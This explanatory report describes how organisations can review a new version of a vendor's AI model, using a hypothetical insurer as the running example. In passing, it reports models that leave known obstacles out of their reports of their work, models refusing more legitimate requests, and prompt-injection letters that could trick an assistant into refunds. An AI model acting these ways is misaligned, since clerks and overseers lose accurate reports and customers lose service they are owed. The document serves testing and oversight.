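# How downstream users can review a new version of a vendor's AI model before adopting it

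## What changes when a vendor updates a model

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, on which others build applications. Few organisations train their own. Most are downstream users, which run their applications on a model rented from a vendor (the company that trains the model or serves it to others). Vendors replace their models often, and they also switch old versions off. Google, for example, released three versions of its Gemini Flash model between 21 July and 2 September 2026. Downstream users therefore have to decide repeatedly whether to move to a new version, usually without access to the weights or training data of either version.

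### What sits behind an API call

An application reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), an agreed format for requests between programs. Each request carries the name of a model, the application's instructions, the input text and often a list of tools, such as a database lookup or a payment function. The model returns text or a request to use one of the tools. Engineers call the code that assembles these requests and controls the tools the harness. The user owns the harness, but the vendor owns nearly everything on the other side of the API and can change it even when the application's requests stay exactly the same.

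The weights matter most. They are the billions of numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A vendor can train new weights from scratch or train existing ones further on examples of the behavior it wants. This further training can change the tone of the model's replies, how often it refuses requests, or how readily it uses tools, even when the underlying model is old.

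The vendor's system has other parts besides the weights. The vendor may put its own system prompt (standing instructions) before the user's text. Safety filters screen inputs and outputs. Serving software runs the model and picks each next word from the probabilities the model computes. A router sends each request to a particular model or copy of a model.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. The promise does not cover the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic, which can all change, and Anthropic warns that such changes occasionally produce "minor differences in observable behavior". These differences may not be minor for every user. If a filter became slightly stricter about descriptions of injuries, most companies would not notice, but it would matter a good deal to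 one that handles accident claims.

A new model may not accept the same API calls as the old one. Many applications set temperature, a parameter that controls how random the model's word choices are. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, calls to Claude 4.7 and later models now fail if they set temperature to anything but the default. Google deprecated the same parameter in July 2026. An application that relied on a low temperature for consistent answers loses that control when it moves to a model that no longer supports the setting.

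### Offered, forced and silent updates

Sometimes a vendor offers a new version and keeps the old one available. Claude Opus 5.5 is out, for example, but Anthropic plans to keep Claude Opus 5 available until at least 24 July 2027, so Opus 5 users can spend months testing the new version or ignore it for now. At other times the vendor retires the old version, and users must move to the recommended successor, some other model or another vendor's product. In a silent update, the served model or the system around it changes without users being told, so they can't review the change beforehand.

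Whether a vendor can switch an application to a newer model version depends on the name the application uses in its calls. A snapshot is a model version that the vendor commits not to change. An alias is a name that the vendor can point to a newer snapshot at any time. Among Anthropic's older names, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot, and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest snapshot of that version. Starting with the 4.6 generation, Anthropic dropped the date, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot even though it looks like an older alias. Reviewers therefore have to check the vendor's documentation to tell which kind of name they are using.

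Google's alias `gemini-flash-latest` switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. An application that called the alias changed models both times without an edit to its code. Google announced both changes in its release notes, so they were silent updates only for users who didn't read the notes.

A different model may answer a request even if the request gives the full version name. On 8 October 2026 Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after its general release, and said in the same note that requests for it now went automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. At Anthropic, by contrast, a call to a retired Claude model returns an error. In May 2026 Google described errors as the typical result for retired models on its separate cloud platform too. For a business process, a redirect is probably worse than an error, because an error stops the service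 and somebody has to look into it, while a redirect keeps the service running on a model that nobody at the user's end has tested.

### How much notice users get

Notice periods differ widely between vendors. The promises in the table come from the vendors' own documentation, as of late 2026 for Anthropic and OpenAI and as of June for Google's *Gemini deprecations*.

| Vendor | Minimum notice before retirement | A recent case |
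|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 (60 days) |
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: notice on 14 October 2026, shutdown on 14 January 2027 (3 months) |
| Google | Advance notice, with no stated length | Gemini 3.7 Flash: deprecation and redirect in one note, 8 October 2026 |

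GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 look like generally available models, which would entitle their users to six months' notice, but the dates in the OpenAI row give them less. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. It gives no such reason beside these dates, though it may do so elsewhere, and by 30 October someone had complained on its community forum of a shutdown "without required notice". Users whose contracts do not fix the notice period should still treat it as a policy that the vendor can depart from, and plan for less.

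The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. When OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5 in June 2026, its *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement; by autumn it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol, with the same December deadline. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google changed both the replacement and the shutdown schedule. In June it gave 16 October as the earliest shutdown date and a Gemini 3.1 Pro preview as the replacement. On 18 September it wrote that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would run until further notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a feed that reposts vendors' announcements, records that Google then deprecated the model on 2 November and from 1 December sent its traffic to Gemini 3.8 Flash. That model belongs to a different product line, and the switch brought breaking changes to the way applications call tools.

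Users can get a model's retirement date wrong because it depends on where they buy the model. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud set their own retirement dates for Claude, and Anthropic tells cloud customers to check which dates apply to them rather than wait for an email. A vendor's consumer products also follow a separate schedule from its API. When OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT in February, it made no change to the API, and API users got their own notice eight months later.

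### Why an update is not a patch

When a software company patches a program, its engineers can list the lines they changed, and testers can concentrate on the functions those lines affect. A vendor that updates a model cannot provide an equivalent list. Further training can slightly change a vast number of weights at once, and nobody can tell by comparing the old and new weights that the model now handles cancellations differently, for example. The vendor's release notes are useful, but they describe what the vendor aimed for and measured rather than listing the changes in behaviour.

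Small changes in training can also have large effects on a model. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) cites machine learning findings that extra training data can lower a model's overall accuracy or its accuracy for the worst-served group of people, and that training on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. Its examples are mostly medical systems retrained on new data. A new generation of a foundation model is usually a bigger change, so the warning has some force there too.

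Nor does a better average settle the matter. Suppose that the old version handles 940 of 1,000 test letters correctly and the new one 950. The new version might have kept all 940 and added ten. It might equally have lost 20 that the old version got right and gained 30 that it got wrong, and the two cases have the same headline score. Hatherley points to a measure that separates them, the compatibility score of Bansal and colleagues (2019):

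C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

If the new version lost nothing, C is 1. With 20 losses, it is 920/940, or about 0.98. Each of those 20 letters is a regression, a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. If they are scattered at random, a user may accept them in exchange for the 30 gains. If all 20 come from customers who write in Polish, the update has broken the service for those customers while improving it on average. C is the same in both cases because it too is an average, so somebody has to look at which letters failed.

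Losses of this kind would trouble users less if they could find out what lay behind them. Hatherley's name for the difficulty is update opacity. It occurs when expert humans cannot, on inspection, say why the current version of a model gives output *y* for an input *x* when a previous version gave *z* for the same *x*. The familiar "black box" complaint concerns one model at one time: why this answer? Update opacity concerns the relation between two versions, and an explanation of the new one's answer, even a good one, leaves it in place. (For language models the definition needs a small repair. They often word the same answer differently from one call to the next, so *y* and *z* have to differ in substance and persistently.)

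Hatherley gives two reasons to treat a model update differently from a colleague's change of mind, which nobody expects to audit. The colleague can answer questions about the change, and one person's change of mind affects far fewer decisions. A language model can also answer such questions fluently, but the new version has no record of how its predecessor reached an answer, so its explanation of the change is a guess.

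People who work with a system learn over months when to rely on it and when to check its output, and an update can suddenly make that knowledge wrong. Hatherley reports that Bansal and colleagues found that the joint accuracy of people and system dropped sharply after updates and recovered only as people relearned how the system behaved. A reviewer who tests the model alone will miss this drop.

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, doubt that fuller disclosure by vendors would solve the problem. They extend the idea of update opacity from the model to the whole system around it, including data pipelines, thresholds and interfaces. They describe three ways in which users can fail to understand a change: nobody recorded the relevant information, users cannot get access to it, or they have it but cannot use it in the time available. A list of every change would solve the first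 two problems but make the third worse. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users only about changes above a threshold of relevance. This is sensible but limited, because a vendor with thousands of customers cannot know which changes are relevant to one user's letters about water damage. That user has to find out by testing.

### What users can see

The tests a user can run depend on its access to the model. Most customers of a hosted API see only outputs. For some models, some APIs also return the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word), often with the probabilities of a few alternatives. These can reveal changes that don't appear in the outputs. For example, if the old version labels a letter "complaint" with a probability of 0.97 and the new version does so with a probability of 0.55, the label is the same, but the new version is much closer to choosing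 a different one.

If a model is open-weight, meaning the vendor publishes its weights, users can run it on machines they control, inspect its internal activations, and keep an old version for as long as they like. Update opacity still remains, because Hatherley's definition already allows for experts inspecting the model. Users of other models depend on black-box testing, which means sending inputs and reading outputs.

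### An insurer with sixty days

A hypothetical insurer uses an assistant built on a vendor's model to sort 50,000 letters a day, draft replies and issue small refunds on its own up to a fixed limit. The insurer calls a snapshot of the model and sees only its outputs. The vendor has announced that it will retire this snapshot in 60 days, the same notice that users of Claude Opus 4.5 received, and has recommended a successor with better benchmark scores. If the successor newly mishandled 20 letters in every 1,000, as in the example above, that would come to 1,000 letters a day. Some of those mistakes would only delay a reply, but others would lead to wrong refunds.

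The order of the review matters, because the old version can answer no more questions once it is gone:

1. Check which version is running, and record its outputs and scores as a baseline.
2. Read the vendor's release documents and decide how deep to test.
3. Run regression tests on the insurer's own tasks, against thresholds fixed beforehand.
4. Search for changes that no test anticipated.
5. Test security and the assistant's conduct with its tools, refunds above all.
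6. Weigh the results, allowing for any part that AI systems had in making the update and for what outside testing cannot show.
7. Accept, restrict or refuse the new version, with a way back prepared.

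## Fixing a baseline and checking which version is running

The insurer will lose access to the old snapshot in 60 days, so it starts the review by recording how that snapshot behaves now. The insurer will later compare the new version with this baseline. Until then, it can also use the baseline to check that the old snapshot still behaves as it did when recorded.

### What to record

If the application calls an alias, the insurer should switch to the snapshot's full name before recording anything. The insurer should also log the model name that many APIs return with each response. This name may show a redirect like the one for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but it is only the vendor's own label.

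Asking the model which version it is does not work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put such questions to several open-weight models 500 times each. The models usually gave their family name and developer, but they answered direct questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. Other companies' models usually posed as Meta's Llama when instructed to.

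For each test letter, the insurer stores whatever it would need to send the same request again, along with the result:

- the model name, the platform and the time of the call
- the full instructions, the letter and any customer records that the harness added
- settings such as temperature and maximum length
- the tool definitions (the descriptions that tell the model what each tool does) and the results the tools returned
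- every output in raw form, including requests to use a tool, with token probabilities if the API supplies them

Tool results belong on the list because live data changes. If a customer's balance has changed since the recording, the model may correctly give a different answer. The harness should therefore return the stored results on a rerun and have no connection to the real refund system.

One output per letter is too few. Suppose the old version labels a letter "complaint" in seven calls out of ten. If the user records only one output, and it is "complaint", a later "query" would look like a change. Ten recorded outputs would show that the old version's labels for that letter already varied.

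Recording 1,000 letters ten times each takes 10,000 calls, a fifth of the insurer's traffic on one day. The insurer should record more than it expects to need, because it can't record more after the retirement date. (A later section covers how many letters a test requires.) It then picks a small fixed set of these letters to rerun daily. With 25 letters and ten calls each, the daily run adds 0.5% to the traffic. The insurer should run this set several times in the first days to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

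### Drift in ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known study of changing model behaviour, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran unedited and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

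The first version of Chen and colleagues' paper persuaded many readers that GPT-4 had got worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor objected that it had confused capability with behaviour. The June snapshot put formatting marks around its code so that it would display neatly, but the marks made the output invalid as a program. Chen and colleagues counted this as a failure without checking whether the code itself was right. When they later stripped out the extra text, the March snapshot scored 52% and the June snapshot 70%. The code had improved, but the marks would still have broken any software that ran the output directly.

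The insurer could have the same problem. If its harness accepts only the single word "complaint" and the model returns "Category: complaint", the letter is misrouted even though the model classified it correctly. Scoring each output twice, once exactly as the harness reads it and once after cleaning, would reveal this. If only the raw score falls, a small change to the harness may be enough.

The prime-number test drew a different objection, which was that every number in it was originally prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composites and found that the March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June one "composite", so neither could tell the two apart. The revised paper tested 500 primes and 500 composites and still found the fall to 51.1%. The two results are probably compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, but most composites in the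 revised test would have had an obvious factor such as 2, 3 or 5, and the March snapshot could apparently recognise those as composite. Either way, if every item in a test set has the same right answer, a higher score could come from better judgement or from a new habit of guessing that answer. The insurer's daily set therefore needs letters from every category, including some that ask for a refund and should not get one.

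Between March and June, GPT-3.5 changed its answer to 27% of a set of opinion questions. Chen and colleagues ran each snapshot twice to see how much of this was chance, a check worth copying. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of questions for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the 27% was a real change. But comparing two snapshots taken three months apart doesn't show when a change happened. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a way to narrow this down by repeatedly putting questions from 21 benchmarks to ChatGPT, some monthly and some daily.

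### The serving faults of 2025

A fixed snapshot would not have protected users of Claude in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes that summer's poor answers to three faults in its infrastructure:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change on 29 August the share grew, and it reached 16% in the worst hour.
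- From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English reply.
- Also in late August, new code for choosing the next token triggered a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem because they were noisy and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. With the compiler bug, the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests tended to go there too, so some users had persistent trouble while others had none. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, announced on 12 September that Anthropic had found the causes and put mitigations in place, more than five weeks after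 the first fault began.

For the insurer, 0.8% of requests would be 400 letters a day. Its daily run of 250 calls would include about two of them, too few to notice. At 16% it would include about 40, but only if the calls went out in an hour when the rate was that high, which is a reason to spread them over the day. The harness can complement the fixed set with simple checks on all live traffic, counting invalid labels, characters from unexpected alphabets and refunds per thousand letters. Anthropic responded with a test for unexpected characters and with continuous evaluations on its production systems.

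### Comparing two sets of outputs

Today's outputs have to be compared with the recorded ones statistically, because the same model can produce different text even with the randomness set to zero. Cai and colleagues ran 100 prompts on two open-weight models, always taking the most probable token. The outputs from API services never exactly matched those from their own copies, probably because of differences in software and in the way graphics processors do arithmetic. For any prompt, a model and its settings define a probability distribution over possible outputs. Let P be the distribution behind the recorded outputs and Q the one behind today's. The user then tests whether P and Q are the same.

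Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, answer it with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two recorded outputs for the same prompt, z and z′ are two of today's, and E is the average over all such pairs. The function k measures how similar two outputs are. Gao and colleagues mainly use one that counts the positions where both outputs have the same token. If nothing has changed, a recorded output resembles today's outputs as much as it resembles other recorded ones, so the MMD is close to zero.

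The test then runs as follows:

1. Send the stored prompts again with the same settings, and collect as many outputs as the baseline holds.
2. Compute the MMD. If the average similarity is 0.62 among recorded outputs, 0.60 among today's and 0.50 between the two sets, the MMD is 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.22.
3. Mix the recorded outputs with today's, divide them at random into two sets of the original size, and compute the MMD again. Repeat this 1,000 times. This is the permutation test, and it shows how large the MMD gets by chance alone.
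4. Count how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. If that happens in 12 of the 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is 0.012.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if P and Q were the same. It isn't the probability that the model has changed, and a high p-value doesn't prove that the model is unchanged, because the test may have used too few outputs to detect a change. An insurer that ran the test every day and raised an alarm at every p-value below 0.05 would get about 18 false alarms a year, or three or four with a threshold of 0.01. After an alarm, it should rerun the set and check whether somebody has edited the harness before it calls the vendor.

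With 25 prompts and ten outputs per prompt, the test by Gao and colleagues had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of open-weight models. It could also detect further training. After a small Llama model was trained for one pass over 1,000 programming examples, the test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs. This is encouraging for a user with a small daily set, since an update aimed at one skill may leave traces in unrelated tasks.

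Those traces may not matter to the user, though. When Gao and colleagues compared MMD with differences in accuracy on a coding task, they found only a moderate correlation (R² = 0.392). A harmless new phrase in every reply could produce a large MMD. The insurer can reduce this problem through its choice of k. For sorting, it can set k to 1 when two outputs carry the same label and 0 otherwise, and run a separate test on the wording of the replies. Finding out what has changed after an alarm still takes other methods, which a later section covers.

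### Detecting a substitute model

A provider may also serve a different model from the one it names. It could save money by using a smaller model or a compressed copy whose weights are stored at lower numerical precision. Researchers call this model substitution, whether or not the provider intends to deceive. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave outputs detectably different from those of the published weights.

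Compression is hard to detect from text alone. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the outputs of four full-precision models from those of their compressed versions, with 10,000 training examples per version. The classifiers were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, although similar classifiers reach about 98% at telling unrelated models apart. Benchmark scores also differed little. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a broad knowledge test, and its compressed version scored 77.84%.

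The equality test also weakened when Cai and colleagues mixed outputs from a compressed model with genuine ones. When 20% of the outputs came from the compressed model, the test flagged a change about as often as it would have with none. On smaller models, its power stayed below 0.2 even when every output came from the compressed version. That is much lower than the 77.4% above, but that figure is a median over several kinds of change, while this experiment used only mild, 8-bit compression.

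Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, make better use of each call by comparing the API with a trusted copy that the tester runs. For each prompt, the tester takes one response from the API and many, typically 100, from the copy. Each response gets a score based on how high the copy ranks each of its tokens among all possible next tokens. The tester then notes where the API's score falls among the copy's scores, as a number r between 0 and 1. If both run the same model, r is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. Over n prompts, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from that pattern:

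ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value of r and the sum runs over all n prompts. A large ω² means that the values bunch together, so the API is probably serving something else. Because the tester sends each prompt only once and can use ordinary ones, a dishonest provider has trouble recognising the audit and answering it with the genuine model.

Honest providers complicate both tests because they choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions, usually without documenting them, and each choice changes the outputs. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in three steps. It first scores each response by how unlikely it is under a trusted copy of the claimed model, compared with the copy's typical output. It then finds the single temperature at which the batch's scores centre on zero, which absorbs most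 of the differences between honest providers. Finally, it counts the responses that still score more than three standard deviations too high and compares the count with a threshold set by running the copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

The method raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings. The equality and rank tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, had no power to detect the substitute in the main settings where Mei and colleagues compared them. These audits were partly simulated, since the genuine responses in each mixture came from a local copy, not a live API.

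The three settings with lower power are the closest to a version review, because in each the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one of them, the method almost never detected the substitute, even when it handled 25% of the traffic and the test used 400 requests. A provider that sent some of its traffic to the previous release could therefore well go undetected.

Token probabilities, which can shift while the label stays the same, give a stronger signal than text. Cai and colleagues got slightly different probabilities from the same model on different hardware and software, so a user has to learn the normal range first. Access is a bigger obstacle. In March 2025 OpenAI's API could return the probabilities of the top 20 tokens at each step, and Anthropic's returned none. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) has the provider and the checker share the random seed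 used for sampling, so they don't have to rely on comparing distributions, but this requires the provider's cooperation.

### What users of closed models can check

The rank test and API-TAIL both need the weights of the claimed model. The insurer's vendor does not publish them, so the insurer has no trusted copy and can use only its own earlier recording as a reference. Gao and colleagues propose their test for this use too. This comparison can show whether the model is the same as before, but not whether it is the one the vendor advertised. If the vendor had served a compressed version from the first day, the baseline would describe that version and every daily test would pass.

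This is less damaging than it sounds, because the insurer is deciding about the service it actually receives. But it means the vendor's published benchmark scores may be for a model running in a different configuration.

A second platform can partly substitute for a trusted copy. Two of Anthropic's three faults did not affect Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, so a customer who sent the same prompts to Anthropic's API and to Bedrock might have seen the outputs diverge. Cai and colleagues point out that platforms also differ when each serves the model it claims to, so the customer would need a record of how much the two platforms' outputs normally differ.

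### What hardware attestation would add

A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter from outside. The hardware can compute a fingerprint of the software and weights loaded there and sign it with a key built into the chip. A customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. This process, called attestation, would let a vendor prove that it is serving the same weights as last month without revealing them. If the proof covered every request, the vendor could not answer some of them with a different model unnoticed.

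Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one Nvidia H100 processor running a small Llama model. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by about 3% and the wait for the first token grew by 16%. Adoption is the harder problem because the vendor has to offer the service, customers need to be able to inspect the serving software, and someone they trust has to publish the correct fingerprint for each snapshot. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

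*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that requires less of the vendor. An outside auditor prepares a secret statistical pattern for each model, which appears in the wording of the reasoning summaries shown to users. The auditor can later check a summary for the pattern without access to the vendor's servers. However, if the vendor generates summaries separately from answers, the check covers only the summaries.

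Attestation proves which model is running, but not that the model behaves well. An attested model can still refuse valid claims or pay a refund to anyone who insists. Attestation also might not have exposed the compiler bug of August 2025, because the servers were running the software Anthropic had meant to deploy.

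## Reading the release documents and deciding how deep to test

After recording the old snapshot's behaviour, the insurer can read what the vendor has published about the new one. A large release usually comes with an announcement, technical notes for developers and a system card, which is a long report on how the vendor tested the model's abilities and risks. These documents can show where the harness will break and which weaknesses the vendor already knows about, even though they weren't written with insurance letters in mind. Suppose the insurer runs Claude Opus 4.5 and is considering Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026.

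### Migration notes and announcements

Migration notes list the changes that developers must make to their code. They are the easiest documents to use, because a single call can check most of their claims. For example, Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, though developers can adjust the effort, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2, a larger model released in November, also returns an error if the application forces it to use a tool, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A harness that forces the model to use a "file this letter" tool, which is a convenient way to get a valid category every time, would need rewriting before the first test.

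Opus 5.5 adds a safeguard called preserved thinking, which stops API users from editing the model's earlier context. According to Help Net Security, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. If the insurer opens a new account to keep test traffic separate, it will test under a restriction that its older production account doesn't have.

Announcements take more work to interpret, because their figures may not apply to a user's own workload. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic puts the running cost at 40% below that of Opus 5 "on typical workloads". Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) attributes part of the saving to a 20% price cut, to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and the rest to using fewer tokens per task. Sorting letters is not one of these typical workloads. Suppose a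 letter with its instructions takes 800 tokens and the answer is a five-token label. At Opus 5's prices, with no reasoning, 50,000 letters cost about $206 a day. If Opus 5.5 reasons for 200 tokens before each label, and the vendor bills those tokens as output, the same letters cost $365 a day.

The recommended successor may be the wrong model for part of the job. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic suggests the smaller Haiku 5.5 for the simplest high-volume work, such as classification and routing. The insurer could test Haiku 5.5 for sorting and Opus 5.5 for drafting replies.

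### Working through a system card

Much of the executive summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 covers dangers that an insurer can leave others to assess, such as the risk that the model could help someone make a novel biological weapon. The table lists the more relevant results, including one from the announcement, next to the insurer's own questions.

| The insurer's question | What Anthropic reports | What the insurer still has to find out |
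|---|---|---|
| Does it sort and draft better? | Gains in coding, computer use and long professional tasks | Accuracy on its own categories, by language and kind of claim |
| Will it refuse ordinary letters? | It rarely refused harmless requests | Whether the filters treat letters about injuries, drugs or hacked accounts as harmless |
| Can a letter trick it into a refund? | Resistance to prompt injection (instructions planted in the input) similar to or better than Opus 5's | How often such a letter succeeds against this harness and this refund tool |
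| Does it treat customers evenly? | Bias results broadly comparable to Opus 5's | Differences between its own groups of customers |
| Does it keep to its limits? | Much less likely than recent models to act outside the boundaries it has | Whether it respects the refund limit |

Directly after the reassuring result on prompt injection, Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. A reviewer whose model reads letters from strangers should check the full card to see which instructions and which setting the warning refers to.

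A larger problem is that the release documents may not compare the new version with the one a user has now. Anthropic mostly compares Opus 5.5 with Opus 5, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 presents that model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. A user moving from Opus 4.5 would have to piece together results from several cards, and the tests change from one card to the next. Small losses could also add up. Four one-point drops might each fall within the margin of error, and no card would show the total loss of four points. The insurer can use its own baseline to compare Opus 5.5 directly with the version it uses now.

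The conditions of the tests matter too. Anthropic tested how Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent without the additional safeguards that it applies in production, so the results don't exactly describe the model that customers use. The production filters also have a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules) while Anthropic works on reducing false alarms. Because the wider margin is temporary, customers can expect another change. When Anthropic narrows it, the insurer's refusal rate may shift even though the snapshot stays the same.

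Filters can also change which model answers. Help Net Security reports that most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 4.8 instead. If an insurer sells cover against hacking, the older model might process some of its claim letters about hacking. The insurer should include such letters in its tests and check whether the response or the documentation identifies the model that answered.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use that involves tools. A company that handles customers' medical details would want to know what data the monitor reads and keeps, and what happens if the monitor raises a flag while the model is processing a refund.

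### Regressions that vendors report

The most useful lines in a card are often those about what got worse, since a vendor has little reason to invent them. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI reported that the "instant" variant of GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor on a jailbreak test, and attributed some of the errors to faulty grading and the rest to what appeared to be a real regression.

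GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, is a more worrying example for the insurer. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both versions of the model were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. If a lookup of a customer's policy fails and the model drafts a confident reply anyway, the clerk who approves the draft will assume that the model checked the policy. The insurer can test for this by making the lookup fail on purpose and counting how many drafts mention the failure.

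Reviewers should check that the document describes the version they will call. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* explains that the model ChatGPT subscribers see as plain "GPT-6.2" is a separate variant from GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. That variant's test results therefore don't automatically apply to the API models. One family name can also cover two releases. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a card for an October update to those models and covers hallucinations, prompt injection and cases that users had flagged.

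Vendors also change cards after publication. On 25 June 2026 Anthropic corrected the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had rated the alignment risk "low" instead of "very low", the rating in the body of the card. It also withdrew its description of a grading change that it had not yet applied to the published scores. The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 wrongly described which data from the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-1 had been used in training. OpenAI added prompt-injection results to the GPT-5.6 card in summer 2026, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) points out that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than attacks typed directly into the chat. A letter is outside content, so a reviewer who had read only the original card would have missed the more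 relevant figure. The insurer should save a dated copy of the card it relied on and check the change log again before rollout. The change log for OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is on a separate page.

### Why published scores transfer poorly

A benchmark score depends on the harness as well as the model. Help Net Security notes that the performance of a single model, such as Opus 5.5, may vary with the task, the tools and the effort setting. Suppose a vendor tests a model on long puzzles with a harness that summarises the earlier steps when the input grows too long, and the model solves 90% of them. With a harness that cuts off the earlier steps instead, the same model might solve only 60%. Both scores would be correct, but neither would show how well the model performs in the insurer's harness, and the gap between them could easily be larger than the difference between two versions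 of the model.

A benchmark may be faulty. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, with automatic tests that check whether a model's fix works. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. In 2026 OpenAI also found many faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro. On a benchmark like this, a gain of a few points could come from the model having learnt what the faulty tests expect.

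Vendors also change the tests between releases. Before testing GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the jailbreak prompts that all its models already handled safely, so that the remaining ones would show differences. This was sensible, but it means the score can't be compared with results on the full set.

According to Mynavi News, Anthropic said when it released Opus 5.5 that small differences in benchmark scores no longer reliably reflect differences in real use. Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on a test of command-line work and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, but Anthropic considered the two models closer in practice than those scores suggested. If a gap of almost eleven points can overstate the difference in the kind of work the benchmark imitates, the scores are weak evidence of how well either model would sort letters.

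### What outside evaluators add

Outside evaluators have less reason than the vendor to present a model favourably, and vendors increasingly give them access before release. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR (a non-profit that tests AI systems) and the evaluator Frontier Design tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

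*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model, but that Fable has stricter safeguards. Results for the underlying model therefore show what it can do, but not what a Fable customer will get when a filter blocks a request. Help Net Security reports that Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests.

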